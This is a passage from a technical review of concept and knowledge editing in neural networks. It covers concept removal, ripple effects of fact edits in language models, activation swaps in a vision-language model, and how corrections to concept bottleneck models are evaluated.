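- tweets, where the task was to detect mentions of other users and the concept was the author's gender;
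- tweets, where the task was to judge sentiment and the concept was the author's race;
- artificial sentences, where the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length.

On the artificial sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, and it fell faster when the task and the concept were more strongly correlated. On the sentence pairs, it also fell to random guessing whenever the two were correlated at all, and on both sets of tweets it fell below 60%. Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. On the artificial sentences, when the task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to drop only after it had come to depend on sentence length more than it had before the removal.

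Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network to do its task while trying to prevent a second classifier from detecting the concept. On the sentence pairs, this reduced the network's reliance on negation words but didn't end it. On the other datasets, it didn't significantly reduce the network's reliance on the concept.

These failures also affect researchers who remove a concept to learn whether a network uses it. They treat a drop in accuracy as evidence that it does, but in these experiments accuracy dropped for classifiers that didn't use the concept. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) measures importance in a related way. To find what separates a beagle from an English foxhound, for example, it subtracts the part of the activations along a concept's direction and records how the prediction changes. If that direction overlaps with another concept's,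 the change in the prediction includes some of the other concept's effect.

Newer methods don't rely on a probe's boundary. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) starts from LEACE, a 2023 method that uses covariances directly. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that reduces each one's covariance with the concept to zero, so that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

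LEACE still changes correlated concepts. In the example, if the concept to remove is the first score, LEACE sets the first activation to 0 and subtracts half of its old value from the second. For activations of (2, 1), the edit is (−2, −1), the reverse of the edit that conditioning gave, and the second score falls by 2.0. Here, erasing a concept with LEACE amounts to setting its score to the average and shifting everything correlated with it to match.

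SPLICE, a method by Holstege and colleagues, adds a second condition, that the activations keep their covariance with a label the user wants to protect. In the example, the activations' covariance with the second score is (1.0, 1.1). LEACE changes this to (0, 0.6), while SPLICE leaves it unchanged. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), which calls the method SPLINCE, notes that keeping only the size of this covariance would be a weaker guarantee.

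SPLICE can't bring back information that the removal destroyed. In the example, both methods leave a single quantity, the second activation minus half the first, which has a correlation of 0.57 with the original second score. SPLICE only passes this quantity to the second probe about three times as strongly as the other method does. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier retrained on the result without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions for every method that removes the same directions.

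The benefit appears when the later layers are unchanged, which is usual with large language models, or when they are retrained with such a penalty. In those settings, Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE did better than LEACE on gender-bias benchmarks, including one where the model predicts professions from short biographies. They also report that SPLICE removed stereotypes while keeping correlated facts.

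However, SPLICE requires the user to specify what to protect. In a network that screens job applications, a user could remove gender and preserve the covariance with profession. If years of experience also correlate with gender in the data, SPLICE may still distort the network's information about experience, because its two conditions cover only gender and profession.

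## Changing a fact in a language model

SPLICE users must list what an edit has to preserve. Researchers who change facts in language models have written much longer lists, which include both the answers that should change and those that should stay the same.

Suppose a model answers that Ana lives in Canada, and someone changes this to Australia. The capital of the country where she lives should then change from Ottawa to Canberra, while her date of birth and her mother's name should stay the same. If the model had placed her in Toronto, her city must change too, but the edit doesn't determine which Australian city replaces it. It is even less clear whether her citizenship should change, since some people who live in Australia are Canadian.

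A probe-based edit changes the activations for one input, while a knowledge edit usually changes the model's weights, so it can affect every later answer. Researchers write the new fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Ana, country of residence, Australia).

### Six kinds of consequence

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called RippleEdits. Ripple effects are the changes that an edit implies for other facts. In the paper's main example, the edit adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince.

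| Category | Example after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas's siblings include Prince | Yes |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Nicholas | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, his full name, include Nicholas | Yes |
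| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | No |

The question about Ana's capital belongs to compositionality I, because it combines the new fact with a fact about Australia.

The last row is less certain than it looks. Under one of the paper's example rules, if two people are siblings, the mother of one is also the mother of the other. If Prince and Nicholas have different mothers on record, either one of the records must change or the two are half-brothers, and the new fact doesn't determine which.

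To build the benchmark, Cohen and colleagues took triplets from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For 2,000 edits they used entries changed after July 2022, which older models couldn't have learned. For another 2,000 they replaced a true object with a false one of the same type, for example making London the capital of France. Half of these false edits were about randomly chosen subjects and half about subjects with heavily read Wikipedia pages.

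For each of 54 relations, the researchers wrote down by hand which other relations depend on it and a rule for working out their new values. A program applied the rules to produce an average of 19 to 27 questions per edit. Relations not listed as dependent supplied the facts that should stay the same. The researchers checked 200 questions and found all of them sensible, but they checked that subjects, relations and objects had matching types, not that each expected answer followed from the edit.

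### What editing methods scored

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested three methods that change a model's weights. ROME makes a small, targeted change to the layers that seem to store a fact. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to adjust the weight updates. The scores cover only edits that succeeded and questions that the model answered correctly beforehand. This table gives the accuracy on GPT-2, averaged over the three sets of edits.

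| Category | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Compositionality I | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Compositionality II | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Relation specificity | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

The first three rows show missing propagation and the last shows collateral change. After an edit, GPT-2 lost more than 60% of the facts it had known about the same subject and should have kept. Logical generalisation was harder for popular subjects, which have many more connected facts to update. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ROME scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

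A much simpler method did best. It puts the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and leaves the weights unchanged. On average it beat ROME by more than 10 points on the model GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. On LLaMA, 71% of its failures were answers such as "unknown", compared with 45% of ROME's. The benchmark counts these as errors because it has an expected answer for every question, but for Ana's new city, "unknown" would be the best answer.

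Later work shows that some of the scores are easier to get than others. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9% of the questions in its RippleEdits test set, the answer already appears word for word in the edit. The answer to every subject aliasing or compositionality II question is, by definition, the new object, so a model can pass by repeating it. Subject aliasing scores were at least 86.8% in every 2023 test. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest category.

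Repetition is a danger because edited models tend to overfit. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT overfitted to the edited subject at rates above 50% in all four models tested. The edited models could still often combine the new fact with others. The results were close to all-or-nothing, with a model either using the new fact and completing the whole chain of reasoning or ignoring the fact entirely.

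*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) separates strong propagation, in which the answer to a two-step question becomes the one the new fact implies, from weak propagation, in which the answer merely changes. Weak propagation isn't enough to show that a model has used the new fact, because an edit that scrambled all of the model's answers would also score well on it.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measure wanted and unwanted changes separately. For wanted changes, they report the share of facts that should change that took their new values. For unwanted changes, they report the share of facts that should stay the same that the model had right before the edit and wrong after it. They tested five methods on GPT-J with RippleEdits.

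| Method | Wanted changes made | Facts wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60% | 66% |
| MEMIT | 58% | 66% |
| PMET | 59% | 66% |
| AlphaEdit | 67% | 71% |
| GLAME | 68% | 54% |

AlphaEdit wrongly changed the most facts, although it restricts its weight change to directions that leave a reference set of facts untouched. As with SPLICE, the guarantee covers only what is specified. GLAME uses a knowledge graph to spread edits and did better on both measures. Huang and colleagues also found more damage where the facts to be preserved lay close together in the edited layer, though they treat this only as a correlation. Their method chooses the new values for the related facts together and abandons an edit if the planned values don't produce the intended answers. They report improvements of at least 7.0% in both propagation and preservation on RippleEdits.

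Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, also try to predict which facts an edit will disturb, from how much the facts overlap in one middle layer's activations. They use "ripple effects" to mean only the unintended changes, so a method that reduces ripple effects in their sense might score badly on RippleEdits.

The newest architectures have had less testing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. With 100 edits to popular subjects, a version of MEMIT often failed to install the new fact because the names were several tokens (word pieces) long. A corrected version installed more of the new facts. Logical generalisation was 33% in one model and 50% in the other, but these figures come from only nine and eight edits respectively, too few for firm conclusions.

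### Why a new fact doesn't determine the rest

The RippleEdits rules assume that an edit has definite consequences. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that often it doesn't. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he could have moved to many places, and there is little reason to prefer one. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to our own where the new fact is true, but people often can't agree on which world that is.

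Edits also lack context. A typical dataset pairs "The Space Needle is in" with "London" and gives no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. People use all of these to decide whether to believe a new claim and what else to believe as a result.

The right conclusions also depend on what a reasoner already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known puzzle about ravens. Seeing a green apple can count as evidence that all ravens are black, because the apple is a non-black thing that isn't a raven. This evidence settles the question if the apple is the last unseen object in the world and every raven so far has been black, but it counts for almost nothing if billions of objects remain unseen. Two models with different background beliefs could therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same edit.

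In Ana's case, the reason for the edit determines which related facts should change. If she moved last month, her citizenship and past employers should stay the same, but her children have probably moved too. If the old record was a mistake and she has always lived in Australia, she is probably an Australian citizen and her past employers were probably Australian. The triplet is the same in both cases, but a move is a change in the world, like a do-intervention, while correcting a record calls for conditioning.

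RippleEdits contains both kinds of edit. Cohen and colleagues use recent facts to simulate updating an out-of-date model, and false facts about random subjects to simulate fixing a wrong prediction. They apply the same rules to both. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts further from the edit should change.

The objection applies only to consequences that depend on why the fact changed, such as Ana's citizenship. Other consequences follow from the new fact and others that nobody has reason to doubt. Canberra is the capital of the country where Ana lives whether she moved or the record was wrong, and Prince has the same siblings under his full name.

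Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has beliefs to revise. A model trained on the writing of many people may reproduce different people's views in different contexts, which would make it unclear whose belief an edit changes. Most benchmarks test edits that replace true answers with false ones, although earlier work found that this is easier than correcting a model's mistakes.

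### A test against an ideal reasoner

To find out how far editing falls short where a right answer exists, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world. They took ten relations from Wikidata and paired them so that one makes values of the other more likely:

- place of education and occupation;
- place of birth and citizenship;
- playing position and sports team;
- sport and time zone;
- type of thing and country.

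They generated 204 million tokens of sentences about this world, with some deliberate errors, and trained a language model with 83 million parameters on them. The model memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

The standard for comparison was a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by counting sentences:

P(school | person) = (1 + sentences giving that school) / (the sum of the same quantity over all schools)

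P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person), summed over schools

An edit counts as 1,000 new sentences, or as just enough new sentences to give the new fact a probability of 0.95. Suppose an edit gives a woman's new school a probability of 0.95 and leaves 0.05 for her old one. If 60% of people from the new school are politicians, and 5% of people from the old one are, the probability that she is a politician becomes 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.57. This makes "politician" the best guess, though far from certain.

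The researchers edited the language model by fine-tuning a small part of its weights. They then looked at the edits that should have changed the best answer to the dependent question, as in this example. The model always gave the edited fact correctly, but it gave the right dependent fact only 1% of the time. Before the edits, it had agreed with the Bayesian model on 97% of those dependent facts. The average gap between the two models' probabilities for the dependent facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59. The model's answers about other people hardly changed, so the failure was almost entirely that the edits didn't carry over to the dependent facts.

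But the 1% depends on the choice of ideal reasoner. The second formula has no term for sentences that state the woman's occupation directly, although the training text contains them. A reader who had seen many sentences calling her a film producer would have good reason to keep that answer after learning that she went to a different school. The formula also doesn't use her occupation as evidence about her school, because it passes changes only downstream, as C²BM does. A reasoner that used all the evidence might have kept some of the old answers that the test marks as wrong.

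Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible and that a larger language model might do better. They also gave their reasoner the correct list of dependencies, which nobody has for the real world.

### Swapping the country behind a flag

A model can fail to use a new fact because the edit never reaches the computation that depends on it. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, tested this by changing a concept while a model was answering a question. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images in text. They showed it images of 50 national flags and asked it to name either the country or its capital.

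For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction in the hidden layers, the one that most raises the word's score at the output on average over many inputs. They used these directions to change Canada to Australia as follows:

1. Run the model on the Canadian flag, and separately on the Australian flag with the same question.
2. Choose a set of word directions for the two countries.
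3. At each layer of the language part of the model, remove the component of the Canadian activations that lies along those directions and insert the matching component from the Australian run.
4. Let the later layers compute the answer.

As a formula, h′ = (I − P) h_Canada + P h_Australia, where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions. The image remains a Canadian flag throughout.

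The direct question asked for the country and the one-step question asked for its capital.

| Words chosen for each country | Country answer redirected | Capital answer redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Its name | Nearly always | Least often |
| Its name, spelling variants, related forms and translations (about eight directions) | Nearly always | Less than half the time |
| The five words that best reconstruct the activations | Nearly always | Nearly always |

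All three edits appear to work if only the country is checked. The five reconstructed directions did better than the eight obvious ones, so the number of directions doesn't explain the difference. The representation of the country seems to be spread over words that don't name it. For the Canadian flag, "maple" had one of the five largest weights in a 25-word reconstruction, although it ranked 116th among the words the researchers could read from that layer.

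The result also depended on the method. An older method swaps only the amounts of "Canada" and "Australia" in the activations. In the paper's example, it changed the country answer to "Australia" but left the capital as "Ottawa". Replacing the activations' component along 25 directions changed the capital to "Canberra". Another method, which removes the Canadian component and adds an average Australian direction, worked less well as the sets of words grew.

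Other answers changed with the country too. In one example, a switch from Ireland to Tunisia changed the model's answer for the capital from Dublin to Tunis and for the currency code from EUR to TND. But the model did not give the Tunisian internet domain or telephone code. Across 51 pairs of countries, answers about telephone codes remained the least reliable, even with the largest set of words.

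Longer chains were harder. In one of 40 such cases, a change from Canada to Greece turned "Ottawa, Ontario" into "Athens, Attica". But when the researchers changed Denmark to Jamaica and asked for the code of an airport serving the capital, the answer changed from CPH (Copenhagen) to SIN (Singapore) instead of KIN (Kingston). Editing the capital as well as the country raised the success rate with every set of directions.

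The capital results may overstate how much of the answer the model works out itself. The model was answering the same question in the Australian run, so its later layers already contained information about Canberra. Huang and Wang excluded the names of capitals when they selected the words, but the directions of other words can overlap with those of the excluded names. Some of the answer may therefore have been transferred along with the country. Taking the Australian component from a run with a different question would help to separate the effect of the country from that of the answer.

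The edited directions also hold only one copy of the country information. In a reverse test, the researchers put the country component from a flag image into a run where the model saw only a grey square. With 35 words, this recovered the correct capital about 85% of the time. But the component was both sufficient and necessary for the answer in only 15% of cases, since the model could usually still answer from the flag after they removed the component. An edit could therefore leave the old country elsewhere in the network, where the model might still use it to answer other questions.

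*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) gives a similar example from a text model, Gemma-3-4B-it, which had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas", in one middle layer, changed the answer from Austin, with a probability of 92%, to Sacramento, with 89%. According to Huang and Wang, swaps in the same study redirected the answer more often at the city's name than at the end of the prompt, so the position of an edit matters as well as its direction.

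The answers to all seven questions in the main flag experiment depend on the country. No question was about something that should stay the same, such as the colours in the picture, so the results measure whether the change spread to related answers as intended, but not whether it also changed things it shouldn't have.

### From facts to concepts

The one-step question is easy to adapt to concept edits. After a doctor sets "bronchitis" to true, checking the bronchitis value shows only that the edit took effect, as the country question did for the flags. We also have to check breathlessness, which should change, and something the edit gives no reason to change, such as an old fracture.

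The RippleEdits answer keys are harder to adapt because they require definite answers. If Ana lives in Australia, her country's capital is always Canberra. But if the patient in the running example smokes, the probability of bronchitis is 0.60. A key that required the model to answer "yes" for bronchitis would be wrong for 40 of every 100 such patients, and one that required "no" would be wrong for the other 60. The expected result has to be a probability, as in Hase and colleagues' test, and it depends on how common each combination is among the patients in question.

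Some links between facts are only probable, though. Cohen and colleagues illustrate ripple effects with the footballer Lionel Messi, whose country of residence changes when he joins a new team. That is usually right, but a player can live across a border from his club. Some links between concepts, on the other hand, are certain. A 7 is always odd, and a face can't have both heavy makeup and no makeup. A program can enforce the certain rules after every edit, whatever the edit's purpose, and use probabilities only for the other links.

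## Test sets where the right changes are known

Judging an edit requires knowing what value every other concept should have afterwards. RippleEdits provides these values for facts, but most research on concept edits doesn't. Instead, researchers correct some concepts, compare the model's predictions with the recorded labels and report the average accuracy. That average mixes intended changes to other concepts with unintended ones.

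### Two counts instead of one average

Suppose a person corrects one concept in a model that has ten others. Given the purpose of her edit, four of the ten should also change and six should not. If five change, including three of the four that should, the edit has caused 75% of the wanted changes (3 of 4) and 33% of the possible unwanted ones (2 of 6).

Average accuracy doesn't show this. If the model got the four concepts wrong and the six right before the edit, fixing three and spoiling two raises its accuracy from 60% to 70%. Another model could also go from 60% to 70% by fixing one concept and spoiling none.

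| What the model does | Wanted changes made | Unwanted changes made | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes five concepts | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 70% |
| Changes one concept | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 70% |
| Changes seven concepts | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 70% |
| Changes nothing, like an ordinary CBM | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 60% |

A doctor who had already checked the six right values would have to check them all again with the model that changes seven concepts, but not with the model that changes one. An evaluation has to report how many wanted and how many unwanted changes a model makes, because a model can avoid every unwanted change by changing nothing and make every wanted change by flipping every concept.

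Where a link is only probable and the key is therefore a probability, the evaluator can ask how much of the right change the model made:

share of the right change = (new probability − old probability) / (right probability − old probability)

When the doctor reports bronchitis, smoking should move from 0.30 to 0.56. A downstream-only model scores 0 for smoking and 1 for breathlessness. In the warbler example, the report should have raised the yellow crown from 0.40 to 0.49, but the SCBM's rule raised it to 0.81, an increase more than four times the right size. For a concept that shouldn't move, the evaluator can report how far it moved.

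Recorded labels are a poor substitute for a key that lists the right changes. Even perfect conditioning turns the answer about smoking from right to wrong for 44 of 100 patients with bronchitis, and scoring against their records would count all 44 changes as unwanted.

### What published evaluations count

Most evaluations of CBMs report only averages. De Felice and colleagues averaged accuracy over the uncorrected downstream variables, although they could have calculated the right changes from the probabilities that come with their textbook networks. Verghese and colleagues measured harm after each correction in a sequence, but only as the loss on the label. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* measures each concept's effect on the output while holding the other concepts fixed, so by design those concepts can neither change as they should nor be damaged.

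*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) has separate columns for "error correction" and "collateral damage", but they appear beside label accuracy in tables about the label, not the other concepts. As a control, the researchers shuffled the concept labels while keeping the number of positive labels per image the same, then edited the concepts as before. On the bird photographs, label accuracy was 53.5% with shuffled labels and 83.2% with the real ones, so the benefit depended on what the concepts meant.

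Research on language models comes closer to the two counts. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark for methods that try to find where a model stores one attribute of a thing, such as the country a city is in. Its Cause score measures how often an edit changes the target attribute, its Iso score measures how often the other attributes stay the same, and a weighted average combines them. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) uses the same two scores with equal weights, so an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, and so does one that changes everything.

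Neither of RAVEL's scores gives credit for a wanted change in another attribute. In one of its examples, an edit that changes Paris's country to Japan should leave its continent as Europe. That is the right standard for testing whether a model stores the two attributes separately, but someone updating a fact would want the continent to change to Asia.

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) applies a similar test to removal. Its models name objects that differ in shape, layout or stroke, using invented words such as "dax", "blick" and "slup". Removing layout from a model's internal representation should leave it unable to tell a blick from a slup, which differ in layout, but still able to tell a blick from a dax, which differ in shape. Accuracy should fall to chance on the removed property and stay above 75% on the others.

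*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports results for every pair of concepts. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into many separate features. They raised the feature for one concept and used probes to measure the change in every other concept. Raising one value of a concept should lower its other values, since they compete, and leave unrelated concepts unchanged. The intended concepts responded, but so did many unrelated ones. The pattern was much the same when the researchers raised the correlations in the training data to 0.9. Kumar and colleagues showed that a probe can pick up a neighbouring concept, so some of this apparent spread may come from the probes.

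The oracle impurity score in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) requires no edits. It measures how well the model's representation of one concept predicts the true value of another, and compares this with how well the first concept's true value predicts it. In the patient example, knowing whether someone smokes predicts bronchitis with a ROC-AUC of 0.69. If the model's representation of smoking predicts bronchitis with 0.90, it contains extra information about bronchitis. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this score with a second score that measures how well the representations of unrelated concepts predict a given concept. High impurity suggests that corrections may go wrong, but it doesn't predict which concepts an edit will change.

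### Artificial data from three causal graphs

In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that correcting every concept reduced the label error to 0% on the bird photographs, but about 29% remained on SkinCon, a set of 3,230 skin images. To investigate why corrections help more on some datasets than on others, they generated artificial data from three causal graphs.

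Each dataset has 100 classes, 100 concepts and 100 examples per class. The program gives every class a list of concept values, about 80% of them "absent", and normally builds the classes in pairs whose lists differ in only two concepts. It then computes each input as

x = Wc + z

where c is the class's list of concepts, W is a fixed matrix of random numbers and z is noise. The graphs differ in what they add to this:

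- **Noisy input:** the program increases the noise z.
- **Hidden concepts:** the program removes a share of the concepts from the model.
- **Diverse concepts:** the program flips each concept value with probability d, so that two examples of a class can differ.

The graph strongly affected how much corrections helped. Halving the label error took two concept corrections with a noise variance of 0.5 and 17 with a variance of 2.0. With half the concepts hidden, about 13% of labels were still wrong after every available correction, compared with none when nothing was hidden. More diversity within a class raised the error both before and after corrections. Halving the error took 12 corrections when each class had its own unrelated list, but only five when classes came in groups of ten with similar lists.

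All these results are about the label. The models in the study overwrite only the corrected concept, so they can't show whether a correction would spread properly to the others. The data could be used to test this, because the program sets every concept from the class and never from another concept. As with the SCBM's synthetic data, a report of one concept's value should therefore change the other concepts, but a forced change to that concept should not affect them.

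How much the other concepts should move after a report depends on d. Take two equally common classes, one with both of two concepts and one with neither, and leave the input aside. Before any report, each concept has a probability of 0.5. After a person reports that one is present, the other should have these probabilities:

| Probability d of flipping a value | Probability of the other concept |
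|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 |

An input with almost no noise would already determine both concepts, so the report should change nothing. Since the experimenter knows the class lists, the noise and d, a program could calculate the right probability of each concept after any report. Shin and colleagues didn't use the data in this way.

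### Robots with known parts

Skirzyński and colleagues created a benchmark of 7,680 cartoon robots that a model has to sort into two kinds, Glorps and Drents. Each robot is defined by nine body parts, including the head shape, the mouth and the feet. The experimenters write the rule that turns body parts into a label, and they decide how often each combination of parts occurs. They can also make a part hard to see by lowering the image resolution.

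The experiments measure label accuracy after corrections. With the right list of seven concepts, an ordinary CBM's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0% when a person with perfect knowledge corrected every uncertain concept, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. With a list that annotators might have drawn up from a limited sample, the CBM's accuracy rose only from 77.6% to 85.7%. Training covered six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four, which no correction could express.

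Because the experimenters control the whole setup, they can show that corrections with similar average accuracy can differ widely in how much they help. Corrections from a simulated expert who answered 80% of questions about concepts correctly gave the CBM 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have given. Corrections from a language model with about the same accuracy gave only 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

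Another experiment shows that a fall in label accuracy does not always mean that a concept has become worse. When an automatic method had chosen or labelled the concepts, true corrections made nearly every model less accurate. The ordinary CBM fell from 71.9% to 53.6% on one such set. The researchers then entered each model's own yes-or-no answers in place of its exact scores. This changed none of the answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models relied on extra information in the exact scores, and any edit destroyed it.

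This makes one of their other results hard to interpret. The energy-based model, which updates the uncorrected concepts after an edit, had a label accuracy of 87.3% before corrections, 85.0% after up to one perfect correction per robot, 85.4% after up to three, and 91.0% after all corrections. The first correction may have made other concepts less accurate, or it may have disturbed the label in some other way, and label accuracy alone doesn't show which.

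The benchmark could answer the question with a small addition. In the longer list, the six foot shapes are separate concepts, but each robot has only one foot shape. If a person sets "pointy square feet" to present, the other five should become absent. The head, the mouth and the four remaining parts should stay the same if the experimenters choose the parts independently. The experimenters would then know whether each of the eleven unedited concepts should change. Researchers could also make two parts occur together in training and separately in the test, then count how often correcting one wrongly changes the other. The coloured-digit experiment with C²BM left this question open.

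Rules can also determine the right changes outside artificial data. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that uses brain scans taken over time to judge how a glioblastoma, a type of brain tumour, is responding to treatment. Some of its concepts are measurements, some are percentage changes calculated from them, and some record whether a change has passed a threshold. When the researchers corrected concepts in random order, performance fell below its starting level once they had corrected more than two. The paper attributes this to contradictory combinations, such as a new measurement beside an old percentage. When someone corrects a measurement, the percentage should change too, and a program can calculate its new value exactly.

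### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as they would have read if one aspect of the meal had been different and everything else the same. The aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or not mentioned. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text for the four aspects and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 5.

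The paper illustrates the design with invented reviews:

| Requested change | Text | Food | Ambiance | Service | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | + | + | − | 4 |
| Food negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | − | + | − | 2 |
| Food not mentioned | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | not mentioned | + | − | 3 |
| Service positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | + | + | + | 5 |

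In these examples, only the overall rating changes with the edited aspect, and the other aspects keep their labels. Real reviews are longer, and a writer who turns the food from excellent to terrible may also drop a kind remark about the service. Anyone can check the labels for this by counting the pairs of texts in which the label changed for an aspect the writer wasn't asked to change. This check should come before the dataset is used as an answer key. If 5% of the aspects meant to stay the same changed in the rewritten texts, a perfect model would appear to make unwanted changes to 5% of them. Some of the differences would be disagreements between labellers, since Skirzyński and colleagues list CEBaB among the datasets with noisy and subjective concept labels.

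Abraham and colleagues built the dataset to test explanations of text classifiers, not edits to concepts inside a model. They run a classifier on the original review and the rewritten one, and take the difference between the two outputs as the true effect of the aspect. They score each explanation method by how far its estimate is from this difference. Most methods they tested couldn't beat a simple baseline.

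The same pairs could test a concept edit. An experimenter would set "food" to negative inside the model while it processes the original review, then compare all its concepts and its rating with those it produces for the rewritten review. This would suit a question about what a different meal would have done to the rating, but not a correction. If a user reports that the model has misread a complaint about the food as praise, the reviewer may well have been unhappy with the service too, so if the model is uncertain about the service, it should lower its estimate. The correct answers for that case can come from the original reviews, which show how often complaints about food and service occur together, but not from the rewritten ones, whose writers were told to hold the service constant.

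### One list of concepts per species

Nearly every comparison of methods for spreading corrections uses the CUB bird photographs, but their concept labels are poorly suited to this purpose. To remove noise from the annotators' labels, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so the 11,788 photographs have at most 200 different lists of concepts, one for each species. For the knee X-rays in the same paper, they kept separate labels for each image.

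Voting strengthens the correlations between concepts. It has the same effect on the bird data as setting d to zero has on Shin and colleagues' artificial data, where a link that should raise a concept to 0.82 then raises it to 1. Some of the variation that voting removed was annotator error, so the raw labels would understate the real links, but some of it was real. Shin and colleagues give the example of the black tern, which has black underparts in most photographs and white underparts in a minority.

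Suppose a model processes a photograph of a black tern with a white belly, and a person corrects the model's value for wing colour to black. The correction makes "black tern" more likely, and a model that spreads corrections also raises "black underparts". This is a wanted change according to the voted labels, although the bird's underparts are white. If the person instead corrects the underparts to white, that correction is wrong according to the voted labels. Shin and colleagues found that a correction reduced the label error for such birds only if it set the concept to the majority's value.

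They also trained models on CUB without the vote. Correcting concepts chosen at random or by the model's uncertainty then did not reduce the label error. Even when they always corrected the worst mistake first, the error began to rise after about ten corrections. An overwriting CBM can't show what would happen in a model that spreads corrections to related concepts, but the result implies that corrections on CUB succeed partly because of the labelling.

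When a bird's wings are out of sight, it is common to enter "absent" for every wing colour, which can introduce errors. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model already had every concept right, and the label error rose to more than seven times its starting level. In a model that spreads corrections to related concepts, a false "absent" for black wings would also lower the predictions for concepts that usually accompany them.

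The gains that SCBMs and similar methods show on the voted labels are therefore good evidence that they learn the links in those labels. They are weaker evidence that correcting one concept would improve the others for an individual bird, and weaker still for an individual patient. Researchers could test this by training on the voted labels and scoring against a few hundred photographs checked by hand, which would show how often a correction replaces what is in the picture with what is usual for the species.

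### What people do when they can edit

Which changes are right after an edit also depends on what users expect, and there is little evidence about that. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 participants. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the model's six concepts included "time pressure". In the other, they sorted photographs of sparrows into two species, and the six concepts included "striped chest". Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's answer, some also saw its concepts, and some could change the concepts and watch the answer update. For the sparrows, the researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, to avoid the errors in CUB's species-level labels.

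| Participants who could change concepts | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong concepts they changed | 22% | 33% |
| Share of right concepts they changed | 9% | 5% |
| Participants who never changed one | 36% | 35% |
| Accuracy on items with at least one change | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items with no change | 83% | 79% |

People aimed their edits at mistakes but left most mistakes uncorrected. The edits were associated with better decisions for the sparrows, where the concepts were easy to see, but made no significant difference for the emails. Participants who chose to edit may have been more careful in general, which could explain part of the benefit.

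Participants weren't asked what they expected to happen to the other five concepts, and the model couldn't change them, since an edit affected only the answer. The figures are still relevant to designing models that spread corrections. Users who change only a fifth to a third of the wrong concepts would benefit from a model that fixes some of the rest, but they would probably also overlook most of the concepts it made wrong. Many of the users' own edits would also be mistaken before the model spread them. If more than 71% of the email concepts were right to begin with, more than half of the edited concepts already matched the record before the edit.

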